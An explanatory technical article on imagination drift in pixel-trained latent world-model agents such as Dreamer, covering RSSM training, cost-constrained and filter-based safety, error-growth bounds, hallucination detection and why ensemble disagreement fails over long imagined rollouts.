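# Imagination drift in latent world-model agents trained from pixels

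## How an agent learns to act inside a latent world model

Imagination drift is a fault of agents that learn by practising inside a model of their surroundings. These agents are robots, simulated vehicles and video-game players that learn from images by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their behaviour to earn more. Real trials are slow, and on a physical machine they can cause damage. Designers therefore train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe, and the rewards and costs it will receive, given its actions. A cost is a separate signal that marks a safety violation, such as hitting an obstacle. The agent then does much or all of its practice on the model's predictions.

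Predicting whole images takes a lot of computation, so most of these models predict a latent state, a compact vector that summarises the observations and actions so far. The model produces an imagined rollout by feeding each predicted state back in as the input for the next prediction. Imagination drift is the growing difference between this rollout and what the same actions would produce in the real environment. It matters most when the model predicts a safe outcome for a dangerous action.

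An early agent of this kind, by Ha and Schmidhuber, learned an image compressor, then a predictor, then a controller, in separate stages. The compressor handled each image with no memory of earlier ones, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design that replaced it, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The Dreamer family of agents grew out of the RSSM, which is still in use. For example, *DiffDreamer* (2026), on agile quadrotor flight, takes DreamerV3's RSSM as its representative framework.

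### One camera image through the RSSM

Picture a small wheeled robot driving towards a goal among posts. At time t its camera delivers an image xₜ. In the first Dreamer that image has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. Three operations turn it into a latent state, written here in the notation of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the paper on DreamerV3:

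- Recurrent state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Predicted state: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Encoder state: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

A recurrent network f first computes the recurrent state hₜ from the previous recurrent state, the previous stochastic state zₜ₋₁ and the last action aₜ₋₁, without using the new image. The recurrent state serves as memory, so if the robot passed a post two seconds ago and has since turned away, hₜ can still store that fact.

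A small network then uses hₜ alone to output a probability distribution over the stochastic state. A sample from this distribution is the predicted state, or prior. The encoder uses both hₜ and the image to output its own distribution, and a sample from that is the encoder state, or posterior. (The sign ~ means "sampled from".) If the robot is rounding a corner, the predicted distribution might cover both "post ahead" and "clear floor ahead", and the image shows which is correct. In the first Dreamer, the stochastic state was a set of 30 Gaussian numbers. DreamerV2 switched to categorical variables, each a choice among discrete classes, as *MuDreamer* (2024) describes.

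Several output networks, or heads, take the full latent state (hₜ, zₜ) as input. The image decoder reconstructs the camera image, the reward head predicts the reward, and the "continue" head predicts whether the episode goes on. Agents with a safety objective also have a cost head, as in *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023).

The model combines a deterministic and a stochastic part because each has a weakness when used alone. A purely deterministic model can predict only one future, which Hafner and colleagues observed in 2018 makes it easy for a planner to exploit the model's inaccuracies. A purely stochastic model has trouble carrying information across many steps, because every step passes it through random sampling. In their experiments, planning needed both parts to work well.

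While the robot is driving, every step ends with an encoder state, so each new image corrects the memory. In imagination there is no image, so the predicted state takes the encoder state's place and goes into f with the next action to produce the next prediction.

### What the training objective rewards

The world model trains on recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. DreamerV3 minimises a sum of three losses over the time steps:

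L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(continueₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

The prediction loss L_pred is small when the heads can recover the image, the reward and the continue flag from the latent state. Its image term trains the latent state to keep enough information to reconstruct the image, and its reward term trains it to keep whatever the reward depends on. SafeDreamer adds a fourth term of the same form for the cost. The image term matters a lot in practice. When Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained the first Dreamer without it in *Dream to Control*, reward prediction alone was not enough, and a contrastive objective (matching latent states to the right images without reconstructing them) solved only about half of the tasks.

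The other two losses tie the predicted state to the encoder state. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The stop-gradient operator, sg, marks a distribution that is treated as fixed during optimisation. L_dyn therefore moves the prediction towards what the encoder infers from the image, while L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards states that are easy to predict.

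That second pull is useful because a latent state that changes unpredictably would be very hard to roll forward. But an encoder could satisfy it by ignoring the image, which would make prediction trivial and leave the latent state empty. The floor of 1 in both losses guards against this. Once the two distributions are within 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) of each other, both terms switch off and training concentrates on L_pred, so each frame can add roughly that much unpredicted information without penalty. Earlier world models needed a different strength of pull for each kind of scene, weaker where single pixels mattered to the task and stronger where the image was full of irrelevant detail. Hafner and colleagues report that the floor and the small weight together let DreamerV3 use one setting everywhere.

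The KL terms compare the prediction and encoder state one step ahead, each time starting from a memory updated with real images. The 2018 paper identified this as a limitation. A model that predicted single steps perfectly would also predict long sequences perfectly, but when a model's capacity is limited, the best one-step predictor is generally not the best multi-step predictor. The paper's remedy, "latent overshooting", also scored predictions several steps ahead. It improved several model designs but was unnecessary for the final RSSM agent, and Hafner and colleagues found the same for the first Dreamer. The DreamerV3 loss also scores single-step predictions, although the agent trains on chains of them.

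### Practising on imagined rollouts

Dreamer learns its behaviour with two further networks. The actor maps a latent state to an action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from that state.

1. Draw stored sequences of real experience and run the encoder over them, which gives a latent state for every recorded moment.
2. From each of these states, let the actor choose an action, let the RSSM predict the next state, and repeat for a fixed number of steps, reading off predicted rewards along the way.
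3. Train the critic to match the returns along these rollouts, and train the actor towards actions that lead to higher returns.

The horizon is usually short, at 15 steps in the first Dreamer and SafeDreamer and 16 in DreamerV3. The first Dreamer drew batches of 50 sequences of 50 steps, so each update covered 2,500 rollouts. The method takes little enough computation to be practical because these rollouts stay in latent space, with no images decoded.

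Most tasks need a horizon far longer than 16 steps, so the critic estimates the return beyond that point. The target for each imagined step is the predicted reward plus a discounted blend of the critic's estimate and the target for the next step; at the last step, the target is the critic's estimate alone. DreamerV3 discounts by 0.997 per step, so if rewards were constant, the first 16 steps would make up only about 5 per cent of the total return, and the critic would estimate the other 95 per cent. A short horizon limits how far the predicted states can drift, but the actor's training signal still depends on more than 16 steps' worth of prediction, because the critic itself learns largely from imagined rewards. DreamerV3 also trains its critic on replayed real rewards, at a lower weight (0.3, against 1 for imagined rewards).

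The first Dreamer trained its actor by passing gradients from the value estimates back to the actions, through the states predicted by the learned dynamics. DreamerV3 instead uses the Reinforce estimator, which makes actions more likely when their imagined return exceeds the critic's estimate, and adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random.

The actor then returns to the real environment, where it acts on encoder states without lookahead and adds the results to the stored experience. This gives the world model fresh data from the states its actor tends to visit, which can correct the model's errors there. An agent trained only on a fixed dataset doesn't get this correction.

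The approach became popular because it reduces how much real experience an agent needs. On 20 simulated control tasks, the first Dreamer averaged a score of 823 after 5 million environment steps, while D4PG, a strong agent without a world model, averaged 786 after 100 million.

### Later designs

DreamerV3 kept the RSSM and added normalisation and scaling techniques that let one configuration work on more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human data. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), replaces the RSSM with a tokenizer that compresses video frames and a transformer that predicts the compressed frames. It learned to collect diamonds from recorded play alone, without interacting with the game during training. Its measures against accumulating error include adding slight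 noise to past frames during generation, which makes the model less sensitive to errors in the frames it has generated. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen, pre-trained vision network (DINOv2) instead of learning its own encoder. It predicts the network's future features and plans by searching for actions whose predicted outcome matches a picture of the goal.

### Safety as a limit on cost

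So far, the only thing that can keep the wheeled robot off the posts is a penalty the designer adds to the reward. An established alternative is to separate cost from reward and have the agent maximise expected reward J_R while keeping expected cost J_C at or below a threshold b. A world-model agent estimates both from imagined rollouts, using its reward head for J_R and its cost head for J_C.

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the two requirements into a single objective:

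max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R − λ (J_C − b)

The multiplier acts as a price on cost. Suppose b is 0 and the robot has two routes, a shortcut with reward 10 and cost 1, and a detour with reward 7 and no cost. At λ = 2 the shortcut scores 8 and wins. At λ = 4 it scores 6 and the detour wins. Nobody has to guess the right price in advance, because training adjusts it. In one SafeDreamer variant the rule is

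new λ = max(0, λ + μ (estimated cost − b))

where μ is a step size that never shrinks. The price climbs while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls towards zero when it is below.

Huang and colleagues built several versions of this into the Dreamer framework. Their "background" variant trains an actor on 15-step rollouts with the weighted cost in its loss. The "online" variants make a new plan at every real step. They sample candidate action sequences, predict their reward and cost, keep those whose estimated cost is under the limit, and refine the search around those that score best. The robot executes only the first action of each plan. If too few candidates are under the cost limit, the planner ranks all of them by lowest cost and ignores reward.

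The variants adjust the multiplier using different costs, which matters for drift. When the online planner uses a multiplier, its value depends on the cost the agent incurs in each real episode. In the background variant, it depends on the cost estimated in imagination. If the world model fails to predict a certain kind of collision, the online multiplier will still rise after the robot hits something, but the background multiplier will not respond to these collisions until new data improve the world model.

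### Safety as a filter on actions

The second approach leaves the task policy unchanged and adds a separate monitor. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) call their monitor a latent safety filter. It adapts Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable.

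The method starts with a safety margin ℓ(z), a learned score that is positive when a latent state is judged safe and negative when it is judged a failure. People, or a simulator with access to the true state, label recorded images as safe or failed, and a small classifier learns to predict those labels from the latent state. Labels can specify failures that would be very hard to write as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag, which was the failure in the hardware experiments.

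The margin covers only the present moment. A second function, the safety value V, extends it into the future:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a; if the model is stochastic, the equation averages over its predictions. The maximum picks the safest available action, and the minimum keeps the lowest margin along the way. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), a negative value means that the system will fail whatever actions it takes. For example, if the current margin is 0.8 but the best action leads to a state with value −0.1, then V is −0.1, and failure is unavoidable even though it hasn't happened yet.

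The two functions behaved differently in a task where a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a known bad sequence of 28 steps, the margin classifier flagged only the final frame, where the red blocks had fallen over. The value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

The latent state in that work has 544 dimensions, too many to compute V exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using a discounted version of the equation that has a unique solution. The training also produces a fallback policy that always picks the action with the highest V. In their simpler navigation experiment, each rollout starts from an encoded real observation and stops after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the training data.

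At run time the filter takes the action that the task policy proposes and predicts one step ahead. If V of the predicted next state exceeds a threshold ε, the action goes through. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. In theory ε could be zero, but the paper used 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm, and noted that practitioners often choose a positive threshold to allow for numerical errors and delays. The rule works for any source of actions, including a person steering the arm by hand, but its abrupt switching can hurt task performance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) found that value functions learned this way are poorly suited to smoother corrections without changes to the training.

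Filters also differ in which parts are trained on the safety labels. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares training a classifier on top of a frozen world model, adding the labels to the world model's loss, and using a separate encoder for safety. In all of these designs, the filter can distinguish two situations only if its encoder preserves the difference between them.

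A cost limit applies to an expected total, so when b is above zero an agent may occasionally violate safety and still satisfy the limit. The filter's value function V instead depends on the single worst moment ahead. A constrained actor is exposed to drift during training, because it learns from whole imagined rollouts. The filter's run-time check predicts only one step beyond a real image, which leaves little room for drift. But V was itself learned from many-step rollouts without images, so it will also miss any danger that those rollouts failed to reproduce.

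## What counts as imagination drift

Imagination drift is a distance between two latent states that share a starting point and a list of actions. Take the wheeled robot again. The encoder turns its current camera image into a latent state s₀ (here the recurrent and stochastic parts together). The world model applies k actions to s₀ without any new images and arrives at an imagined state ŝₖ. The robot then carries out the same k actions on the real floor, with the encoder taking in every new image, and this produces the encoder state sₖ. The drift after k steps is

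e(k) = ‖ŝₖ − sₖ‖

where the double bars stand for distance. The actions have to match, because otherwise the gap would also include the effect of steering differently.

Hiremath (2026) uses the same term in *GIRL*, a paper on a Dreamer-style agent of that name, and argues that drift is the central failure of latent world-model agents at long horizons. Hiremath's per-step measure is the KL divergence from Dreamer's loss, which covers one step at a time and so can't show errors building up. A second measure, the Drift-Fidelity Metric, averages the divergence along a whole rollout and is closer to e(k). As written, though, its formula gives GIRL's predictor some features of the later real images, which a strict test of imagination would withhold.

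The size of the drift depends on more than the number of steps. In *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a discriminator network cut off imagined rollouts of a simulated swimmer when its score indicated that they were unreliable. Rollouts from two of the six starting states ran nearly to full length, those from two others reached a moderate length, and those from the remaining two were cut off almost immediately.

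Latent distance also has no natural unit. Each trained model has its own coordinates, and *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that latent errors from two models are therefore not comparable physical quantities. An e(15) of 0.5 could be harmless in one model and serious in another. It helps to read something physical out of the latent state, such as the robot's position, and compare it with its true value.

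### Three kinds of rollout

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained RSSM agents on four simulated control tasks and collected three kinds of rollout from each, with 1,000 random starting states and 50 steps per rollout.

- **One-step predictions from encoder states.** At every step the model predicts the next state from an encoder state, which already includes the latest image. Errors have no chance to accumulate. (The paper's name for these is "posterior-informed" rollouts.)
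- **Open-loop rollouts.** The model starts from one encoder state and then builds on its own predictions, under a list of actions fixed in advance. This is the setting in which e(k) is easiest to measure.
- **Closed-loop rollouts.** The model again builds on its own predictions, but the policy chooses each action in response to the current imagined state. Dreamer trains its actor on rollouts of this kind.

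In a closed loop, an early error also changes the actions that follow. If the imagined post stands slightly too far to the left, the policy will steer differently than it would on the real floor. The imagined run can be compared with a real run in which the robot either drives itself from the same start or replays the actions that the policy chose in imagination. Only the replay measures drift as defined above. The other comparison mixes drift with the change in actions. When the two action sequences diverge, the error bound that Li and colleagues derived gains an extra term proportional to the difference between them.

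Berger and colleagues trained an additional decoder to read body positions out of the latent state. They then replayed the imagined actions in the simulator from the matching physical start and compared the simulated positions with the decoded ones. One-step predictions from familiar starting states stayed accurate for all 50 steps. In closed-loop rollouts, the discrepancy grew from both familiar and unusual starts, even as the imagined states moved towards well-known regions of latent space. A good one-step score is therefore weak evidence that the rollouts used for training are accurate.

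### How a small error can grow

A short derivation shows what the growth depends on. Let f(s, a) be the state that the model predicts after action a, and F(s, a) the encoder state that the real environment would produce. Two numbers describe the model:

- ε is the largest error that f makes in one step when it starts from the correct state.
- L, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which f stretches the distance between two states under the same action. With L = 1.2, two states that are 0.10 apart can be up to 0.12 apart one step later.

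After k steps the imagined state is ŝₖ and the real one is sₖ. The trick is to insert f(sₖ, aₖ), the prediction that the model would have made from the correct state, and to apply the triangle inequality:

e(k+1) = ‖f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − F(sₖ, aₖ)‖

≤ ‖f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)‖ + ‖f(sₖ, aₖ) − F(sₖ, aₖ)‖

≤ L · e(k) + ε

The model stretches the old error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. Since the rollout starts at the encoder state, e(0) is zero, and repeating the step gives

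e(k) ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε (Lᵏ − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply kε when L = 1. With ε = 0.01 the bound works out as follows:

| Steps k | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 11.8 |

At 15 steps, a common training horizon, the bound for L = 1.2 is nine times the bound for L = 0.9, although the one-step error is the same. The bound for L = 0.9 never exceeds ε / (1 − L) = 0.1, however long the rollout.

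Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version in which L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's, if the one-step error bound holds everywhere. They also showed that the bound is tight when the model is deterministic and linear. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, restate the result for latent rollouts and avoid the recursion by training a model to predict a block of future states in one pass. The definition of drift still applies to such a model, because its fifteenth predicted state can be wrong even though no error passes from step to step.

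Measurements in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) give a rough idea of how large L is in practice. Bhand and Joshi ran pairs of latent states forward for 20 steps under matching actions and reported the 95th percentile of the factor by which the distance between them grew. For a video predictor trained on moving digits, this fell from 4.96 to 1.01 when they added a training loss for agreement over several steps. On two control tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, it stayed between about 1.7 and 3.2 whatever the weight of that loss. A constant L of 1.2 would allow growth by a factor of 38 over 20 steps, so the distances in these models grew much less than the right-hand column of the table allows. Spread evenly, the growth on the control tasks comes to a factor of roughly 1.03 to 1.06 per step, which would put the bound at 15 steps near 0.2. But these were small models,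 and a percentile of sampled pairs doesn't limit how much the distance could grow for the worst pair.

A low L does not by itself make a model better. Li and colleagues built a Dreamer-style model that let them limit how strongly the core of the latent dynamics stretches or shrinks differences, and trained six versions on a simulated drone with laser range sensors. Raising the core's stretching factor (its spectral radius) from 0.943 to 1.026 multiplied the squared latent error after 64 steps by about 44. The version with the strongest shrinking, 0.849, had the lowest latent error, but the versions at 0.881 and 0.943 predicted the sensor readings and rewards better. Strong shrinking makes all trajectories look alike and erases information, so a small e(k) is desirable only if the latent state still contains what the task depends on.

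The bound can also be extremely loose. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) estimated how fast errors grow in models that represent the world as a network of connected items, comparing seven network shapes. Fully connected networks had an estimated growth factor of about 225 per step, yet their median 32-step error was the lowest of the seven, and none of three runs diverged. All three runs diverged on another shape with an estimated factor of only 24.

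### What the recursion assumes

The first requirement is a true map F, meaning that the current encoder state and the action determine the next encoder state. This kind of property holds by construction in imagination. Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer's imagined environment as fully observed, because each model state depends only on the previous one and the action. The model may still sample at random, which the derivation leaves out. Real encoder states aren't guaranteed to have this property. If the latent state no longer encodes a post behind the robot, the same state and action can lead to different images, and no choice of f will make ε small.

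The derivation also needs ε to hold at every real state that the actions reach, whereas training and validation report an average over recorded data. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the actions lead only to states that the data cover, the average error on the states reached is at most a fixed multiple of the average error on the data. If the actions lead outside those states, a model can have zero error on all its data and an arbitrarily large error on the states reached. In the paper's planning experiments, success rates differed by 14 points between training runs, and one-step validation error was essentially uncorrelated with the differences. Similarly, L has to hold at every imagined state, and the training data may contain nothing about some of those states.

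### Impossible states and false ones

Researchers often describe drift as imagined states leaving the data manifold, the set of latent states that real observations produce. Hiremath, for example, writes that accumulated errors push imagined states off the manifold on which the model was trained. This description conflates two different failures.

In one kind of drift, the imagined state matches nothing a camera could record. It might decode to a post that has half dissolved into the floor. In the other kind, the imagined state is ordinary but wrong for the actions taken. It decodes to a sharp view of clear floor, when the same actions would in reality have left the robot facing a post. This second kind of state is still on the manifold, and it is worse for safety because nothing about the state itself looks wrong.

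(Some authors use "off-manifold" in yet another way. You and colleagues define the manifold as the region that the training data cover, so a real view from a corridor that the robot never visited would count as off-manifold. "Out-of-distribution" is the clearer word for that.)

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, give a definition that is precise enough to separate such cases. From a latent state z and an action a, let R(z, a) be the set of next states that the environment allows, and let R(z) be the set of next states that it allows under any action. A prediction is a "latent hallucination" if it lies outside R(z, a). There are two types:

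- **Unreachable state:** the prediction is outside R(z), so no action could have led there. A wall dissolves, or the agent passes through one.
- **Incorrect action outcome:** the prediction is inside R(z) but outside R(z, a). Some other action would have led there.

This division doesn't exactly match the edge of the manifold. If the imagined robot jumps across the room in one step, the new view is an ordinary image on the manifold, but the robot couldn't have reached that state from its previous one. A plausibility check can catch the jump only if it uses the previous state. A check that compares each imagined state only with the one before it would still pass a rollout that took one wrong turn early and continued accurately from there. The paper's definition for rollouts avoids this problem by comparing the state at step k with every state reachable from the real start under the full list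 of actions.

### Finding hallucinations without labels

MEND, the method that accompanies this definition, works on a frozen world model and needs no examples labeled right or wrong. Alrasheed and colleagues tested it with published DINO-WM models in two deterministic navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze. Each latent state in these models is a grid of 196 tokens, and each token is a list of 384 numbers describing one image patch.

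MEND is a separate network of 10.3 million parameters, trained only on real transitions from about 500 trajectories. Each training example takes two successive real states and adds noise to the second, giving z′ + σn, where n is standard Gaussian noise and σ is its scale. Given the first state and the noisy one, the network learns to output −n/σ, which points from the noisy state back towards the real one. This output approximates the score, the direction in which the probability of a next state rises fastest. At a small distance r from the set of reachable states, the score has a length of about r/σ² and points to the nearest reachable state.

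The output's overall length measures how implausible a prediction is, and its length at each token shows which part of the image is wrong. The prediction can also be moved along the output to try to correct it.

In the detection test, predictions with above-median error counted as incorrect. Detection was scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is chance). MEND reached 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze. A single Gaussian distribution fitted to valid states reached 0.65 and 0.63, so MEND's advantage on PointMaze was small. In locating the wrong tokens, MEND scored 0.71 on Wall and 0.87 on PointMaze on the paper's precision–recall measure, where a random guess scores 0.50.

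Errors can be located because they concentrate in a few patches. The concentration is only mild in single-step predictions, where the most suspicious fifth of the tokens held about a third of the total error, compared with a fifth under an even spread. In deep rollouts, the most suspicious fifth held over 80 per cent. In one PointMaze example, the imagined agent had wandered into a part of the maze that the real one never visited by step 17. Most of a maze image is static wall and floor, which would help explain the concentration.

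Correction achieved less. A single correction step improved 98.5 per cent of predictions on Wall and 99.5 per cent on PointMaze, but it reduced the latent error by only 6.4 and 3.0 per cent respectively. Correcting only the first step of a rollout had no lasting effect. Correcting every step on Wall reduced the error by 8.2 per cent at the first step and 3.5 per cent at the ninth.

### The part of the error that a plausibility check misses

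Alrasheed and colleagues explain the modest gains geometrically. They treat the reachable states as a smooth surface in latent space, and a prediction error as an arrow from the true next state to the predicted one. Part of the arrow sticks out of the surface and part runs along it. MEND's score points toward the nearest spot on the surface, so it can correct only the part that sticks out. A prediction displaced purely along the surface is itself a reachable state, so the plausibility score does not flag it.

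For the wheeled robot, the part along the surface might be a shift in position. Suppose the action should have moved the robot 10 centimetres, but the model predicted 30. If a stronger motor command could have moved it 30, the imagined view is one the robot could really have had, with the right walls in the right perspective. A check that uses only the previous state and the prediction can't detect that this action didn't lead there.

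The paper calls this remainder an aleatoric floor, meaning randomness that no model can remove, and concludes that no corrector could recover it. That seems too strong for these experiments. Both environments are deterministic, so the action determines which reachable state is the true one, and a more accurate dynamics model would predict it correctly. The limit applies to checks that ignore the action. The small gains also don't prove that most of the error runs along the surface, because the method takes small steps and pulls each edit back towards the original prediction.

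Adding the action to the check did not improve detection. The researchers trained an inverse model, which infers the action from two successive states, and used the mismatch between the inferred and real actions to flag drift. Its AUROC on Wall was 0.49, no better than chance. They attribute this to the world model receiving the action as an input, so even its false predictions tend to look consistent with that action. MEND scored 0.799 with the action as an extra input and 0.801 without it.

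### When the world is random

The definition so far compares one imagined state with one real state, so in a random environment the error can be large even for a perfect model. Suppose the robot crosses a wet patch and slips left or right with equal probability. A perfect model predicts those odds, but if it samples "left" and the real robot slips right, e(1) is large. Missing information has the same effect even in a deterministic environment. For example, when the robot rounds a corner, the best possible model may only be able to predict the probability that there is a post.

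The remedy is to define drift as the distance between the distribution of imagined states after k steps and the distribution of encoder states that the same actions would produce over many real attempts. Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In their example, an environment adds or subtracts c₁ at random, and a model adds or subtracts c₂. However close the two amounts are, the KL divergence is infinite unless they are equal, whereas the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|. Their theorem uses the Wasserstein distance, so the numbers in the table above also apply to random environments.

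Measures that compare a forecast with a single real outcome will count some of the environment's randomness as drift. In the slipping example, the correct forecast gives each outcome a probability of one half, but the encoder is certain of "right" once it has the image, so the KL divergence between them is 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2). Hiremath's metric would therefore count drift at every slip, even for a perfect model. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that their error labels would have the same problem outside deterministic environments. An experimenter can avoid this problem in a simulator by resetting it and repeating the same actions many times. This is harder with a physical robot, which rarely returns to exactly the same starting state.

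### When the encoder is wrong from the start

The definition also takes the encoder state as its reference, and the encoder can be wrong. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model of the Dreamer 4 type on 200 tasks and classified hallucinations into three types. They illustrate one of these, perceptual hallucination, with a maze layout that was not in the training data. The reconstruction can place the agent and the goal correctly but show the walls of a maze from the training data. This error occurs before any rollout begins, and any rollout that follows will keep the wrong walls.

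Drift measured in latent space may be zero here, because the imagined state and the later encoder state can match exactly while both represent walls that don't exist. It makes sense to treat this as encoder error rather than drift, since better dynamics would not fix it. The agent could still drive into a real wall, so a safety test needs a reference outside the model, such as true positions from a simulator. The starting error e(0) is no longer zero when measured against that reference, and the bound gains a term Lᵏ · e(0), which Song and Cai include in theirs. With L = 1.2, a starting error of 0.01 can grow to 0.15 in 15 steps before the model's own one-step errors add anything.

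An encoder error can also look like drift in the dynamics. In the experiments of Berger and colleagues, one-step predictions from unusual starting states began with a high error in body position, which fell as new images refined the latent state. If a rollout had begun from one of those poor encoder states, even perfect dynamics would have carried the initial error forward while the encoder corrected it. The gap between the rollout and the encoder's estimates would have grown because of the error in encoding the first image.

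## Why imagined rollouts return to familiar states

An imagined rollout can go wrong by drifting back to states that were common in training. Suppose a robot is balancing a pole, and x measures how far the pole leans from upright. The real pole is falling, and each step multiplies x by 1.1. The robot's world model was trained mostly on poles close to upright, and it predicts that each step multiplies x by 0.5. The real and imagined rollouts both start at x = 1.

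To detect when the model is unreliable, the designer also trains an ensemble of predictors that learn the same transitions separately. Their predictions should differ more where data were scarcer, so the spread, called ensemble disagreement, serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of data). In this example, five predictors multiply the imagined lean x by 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, so the standard deviation of their predictions is about 0.07 times the lean.

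| Step | Real lean | Imagined lean | Error | Ensemble disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 1.21 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.002 |

After five steps the real lean is 1.61 and the imagined lean is 0.03. The error has grown at every step, but the disagreement among the predictors has shrunk by a factor of 32, because they all predict that an upright pole stays upright. They receive only the current imagined state, which retains almost none of the original lean.

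A model with the opposite fault would be less misleading. If it multiplied x by 1.2, the imagined lean after five steps would be 2.49 and the error 0.88. Five predictors with multipliers spread just as widely around 1.2 would then disagree by 0.18, two and a half times as much as at the start. This rollout is closer to the truth than the damped one, though it looks wilder, and its uncertainty estimate rises with its error.

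The error bound from the previous section does not apply here, even though the damped model has L = 0.5. The one-step error at a real lean of x is 0.6x, which keeps growing as the pole falls, so no single ε bounds it.

### The experiment

In a *Reinforcement Learning Journal* paper, Berger and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in RSSM agents. They used four simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move forward. Each task had five training runs with different random seeds, each lasting one million environment steps. The experiments covered both the Gaussian latent state of the first Dreamer and the categorical one of its successors, but left out the other changes in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3.

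Each world model has an ensemble of five predictors, trained alongside it to predict the next latent state. The RSSM generates the rollouts, and the ensemble only scores each step by how far its five predicted distributions diverge. No gradients flow from the ensemble into the world model, so adding the ensemble doesn't change what the agent learns.

Berger and colleagues used the ten states in each run's rollouts on which the ensemble disagreed most as unusual starting points, and the ten on which it disagreed least as familiar ones. They measured the true error with the decoder and the simulator replay described earlier. Training the decoder with the world model barely changed the agents' performance.

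### Attraction, uncertainty and reward

The evidence for attraction comes from maps of how latent states change during rollouts. For each task, Berger and colleagues took the best-performing run, reduced its latent states to two dimensions with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions of greatest variation), and drew arrows for the movement from one step to the next. Most rollouts followed a dominant flow, and those that began in unusual states moved towards it and joined it. This happened on all four tasks and with both kinds of latent state. The researchers call the flow an attractor, a region towards which trajectories move from outside.

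For contrast, they made the same map for a model that predicts physical state variables, such as joint angles and velocities, of a similar simulated cheetah. The model's rollout from an unusual start became unstable, with large errors and high ensemble disagreement, as in the model with the factor 1.2. Ensembles have a good reputation in that setting because their predictors disagree when a rollout reaches unfamiliar states.

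In the RSSM, ensemble disagreement was high at first in rollouts from unusual states, but it quickly fell to about the level seen in rollouts from familiar ones. The error in body position kept growing in both cases, so after the first few steps low disagreement no longer meant an accurate prediction. Disagreement still flagged single transitions that the data cover poorly, which is what the ensemble was trained to do. Several methods, including some latent safety filters, assume that it also tracks error accumulated over many steps.

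The third result is that the model systematically predicted too much reward in closed-loop imagination. Berger and colleagues measured this by subtracting the reward that the simulator gave for a sequence of actions from the reward that the model had predicted for it. Predictions were accurate as long as the model received images. The proposed explanation is that familiar states are also high-reward states. An agent that has learned to run fills its stored experience with running, so a rollout that returns to familiar states returns to running, and the reward head predicts the high reward that running earns. In the toy case, the model would predict the reward for an upright pole when the real one is on the floor.

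The paper plots these effects but gives no magnitudes in its text. Reporting the correlation between disagreement and error at each step would have made the second result much easier to compare with other work.

### How far the evidence goes

The maps are the weakest part of the evidence. A Gaussian RSSM of the size used here has 230 latent dimensions, and two rollouts that meet on a two-dimensional map can be far apart in the other 228. Berger and colleagues describe the maps as observations, not definitive findings. The choice of rollouts does count in the maps' favour. From the unusual starts, the researchers mapped those whose rollouts had the highest average disagreement over the whole horizon. This favours rollouts that stay strange, yet they still joined the main flow.

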